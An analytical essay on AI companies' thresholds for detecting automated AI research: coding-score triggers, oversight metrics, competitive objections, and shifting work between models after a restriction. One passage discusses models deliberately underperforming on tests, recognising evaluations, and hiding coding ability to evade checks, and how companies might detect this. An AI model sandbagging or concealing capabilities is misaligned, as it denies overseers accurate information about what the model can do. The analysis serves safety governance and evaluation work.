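If the safeguards take a month, the company can wait for the research test and avoid most of the false alarms. If they take six months, starting at the coding bar removes most of the unprotected time. If they take a year, starting at the coding bar is still too late and only halves the unprotected time, so the best response is a lower bar or permanent preparation.

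Money spent on securing a harmless model after a false alarm is not wasted if the model's successor will need the same security a year later, because the company has only paid for it early. But restricting the harmless model prevents it from doing useful work, and that loss can't be recovered.

As models improve, the bar also rules out fewer of them. A critic quoted by LessWrong forum user wunan complained that all of Anthropic's AI R&D tests were close to saturation and gave very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. A company could raise the bar to make it informative again, but it would then give less warning.

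### What to measure after the alarm

The closer tests should cover what a coding score leaves out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research, how this affects progress, and whether people can still oversee it. The paper criticizes the existing data, which consist mainly of benchmark scores and cover software engineering much better than choosing between research ideas. The table shows the six metrics that would do most to correct a coding trigger.

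| What a coding score leaves out | Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How AI has changed researchers' work | Software that records how researchers divide their time | It misses thinking away from the screen, and staff may object to it |
| Whether people still add anything | Trials comparing people alone, AI alone and both together | They are expensive, and the results depend on how skilled the people are |
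| Whether AI contributes to important judgements | A survey after each major decision, such as launching a training run | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Whether the company has chips to test more ideas | How it divides its computing power between uses | Companies regard the figures as highly sensitive |
| Whether computing is replacing labour | Computing's share of R&D spending | Chip prices and larger training runs also affect it |
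| What agents may do without supervision | A list of permitted actions and the human approval each needs | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The time-tracking software would use AI to sort a researcher's on-screen work into activities such as debugging code, designing experiments and reviewing agents' work. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift from doing research to directing and checking agents as strong evidence of automation. The data would also reduce the guesswork in estimates of researcher uplift such as Kwa's.

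The share of R&D spending, including wages, that goes to computing is easier to obtain because companies already keep these accounts. The paper calls this the capital share. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research, $3 billion on research staff and $1 billion on everything else. Its capital share is 60%. If it later spends $16 billion on computing and still spends $4 billion on the rest, the share rises to 80%. The increase could mean that agents are doing work the company would otherwise have hired people for, or that the company has trained a larger model.

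Figures on how the company divides its computing power between running agents for its own staff, training models and serving customers would help to tell these apart. If internal use grows much faster than customer use, the company is probably automating its work and not just expanding. The figures would also identify a company with too few chips for its coding agents to speed up research much, where a high coding score is likely to be a false alarm. Of the six metrics, this one would correct the most errors, but it is among the hardest to get companies to publish. According to Chan and colleagues, many leading companies stopped disclosing in 2024 even the computing power for their main training runs.

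The trials comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI would cover a case that tests of whole research tasks miss. If people working with AI achieve far more than either does alone, AI may be accelerating research long before it can do the job by itself. The number of researchers is also on the paper's list, but it is a less reliable sign. Until AI can do everything, it may make each person more valuable, so a company could keep hiring as its research accelerates. A company should therefore not cancel a coding alarm just because it still has plenty of human staff.

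Most of these metrics lag behind events, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so they can confirm or cancel an early warning but not replace it. They may also barely change at the most important moment. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 95% of the original research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research can go at most 20 times as fast. When AI takes over the last 5%, that limit disappears, but the share of work automated rises only from 95% to 100%.

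Companies might also understate automation for fear that governments will intervene. The paper suggests that outside organisations collect some of the data, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures, perhaps publishing only industry totals. OpenAI has gone further in one respect, saying that governments should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement.

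### Objections to giving coding weight

AI companies sell coding ability, so they will improve it as fast as they can and pass any coding threshold early. They may then ignore the threshold or raise it. Anthropic has already downgraded one threshold to a checkpoint, and in March 2025 it promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. A coding threshold is especially exposed to competitive pressure because a competitor that ignored it could offer customers a better product.

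An early-warning threshold, however, is meant to be crossed early. A high coding score is also hard to hide because it helps sell the model. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong benchmark results to publish them voluntarily, for marketing and recruitment, whereas no company would advertise its model's skill with pathogens. A company may have good reason to raise the threshold, such as finding that the models above it are harmless. A framework could allow this but require the company to finish the closer tests and publish the results first.

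This reply does not work for a safeguard trigger. If a test that is usually wrong forced a company to restrict its best-selling product, the company would have a strong motive and a respectable argument for changing the rule.

Another objection is that focusing on coding would draw attention away from biological and cyber risks. In METR's comparison, all six companies whose frameworks covered automated AI research also covered both of these risks. These companies have limited time and staff for testing before a release, but the coding test would take little of either, and they would run it anyway to see how good their product is. Biological tests need different experts, and a coding trigger should lead companies to run hacking tests sooner.

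Following up on coding alarms could crowd out other tests. If each of the ten alarms in the invented example led to a study as large as METR's at Anthropic, the studies would take more than five person-years, most of it spent on harmless models. A company can prevent this by starting with smaller checks and by committing to its biological and cyber tests in advance, so that a coding alarm can add tests but never replace any. The objection is stronger against making coding a testing priority, because that rule by definition gives coding a larger share of the effort.

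Models might also do worse on tests than they could, because testers give them poor instructions or too little time, or because the models underperform deliberately. Chan and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. According to METR, only seven of the twelve frameworks it compared committed the company to drawing out a model's full ability. Magic's framework, which had the clearest coding trigger, did not.

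Underperformance is most damaging in a rule-out test. In the invented example, if one of the three dangerous models had scored below the bar, the company would have cleared it and might not have examined it again. An early-warning trigger would also miss that model, unless another test caught it.

The best way to check a low score on a coding test is to compare it with the model's ordinary work, which companies can observe because they release coding models to customers and use them every day. A model that writes most of a company's code but fails a programming test should arouse immediate suspicion. This check is much harder for biological weapons, because no honest user asks for the full task. A model that also hid its coding ability at work would evade the check, but it would not speed up research while it did so. The check is weakest just after training, before anyone has used the model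 much, so a company should treat an early low score as provisional.

### When a company can switch models

A well-chosen trigger achieves little if the safeguards apply only to the model that set it off and the company can shift its work to another. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to its more secure research environments because it was concerned about the model's hacking ability. In the following week, OpenAI reported, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise made up for about 85% of the fall.

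These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of those chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that when it introduces new controls, computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Researchers also told the company they had found other uses for the chips.

The evidence covers a single week and only reinforcement learning. In the weeks before the restriction, most Astra-class runs had been tests of new safety and security measures, so some of the fall may have happened because those tests had finished. The figures also don't show how useful the other experiments were. If the other models were much worse to experiment on, research could have slowed even though the chips stayed busy.

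Moving work from Astra to weaker models is a success if the worry is that Astra could break into computers, because the dangerous model then runs less often and in a safer place. But it defeats much of the purpose of restricting Astra if the worry is that AI research is going too fast.

Coding agents are probably even easier to replace than the model OpenAI restricted, which researchers were experimenting on. Suppose a company's best agent passes a coding bar and gives its researchers a 2.8-fold uplift, while the previous agent falls just short of the bar and gives them a 2.5-fold uplift. If the company complies with its threshold by returning to the old agent, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress slows by only about 6%.

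A company can still use one model's coding score to start an investigation, but safeguards against fast research have to cover every model doing the research. They could include monitoring all agents with access to the company's code, or limiting agents' total computing power. Anthropic's threshold avoids part of the problem by measuring the pace of the whole company.

OpenAI argues that debates about the pace of AI should also consider how best to use the chips that new controls affect. A company that restricts a model to gain time for its safeguards could decide in advance to use the freed chips for safety research. Otherwise, they will probably go to whichever experiment is next in the queue.
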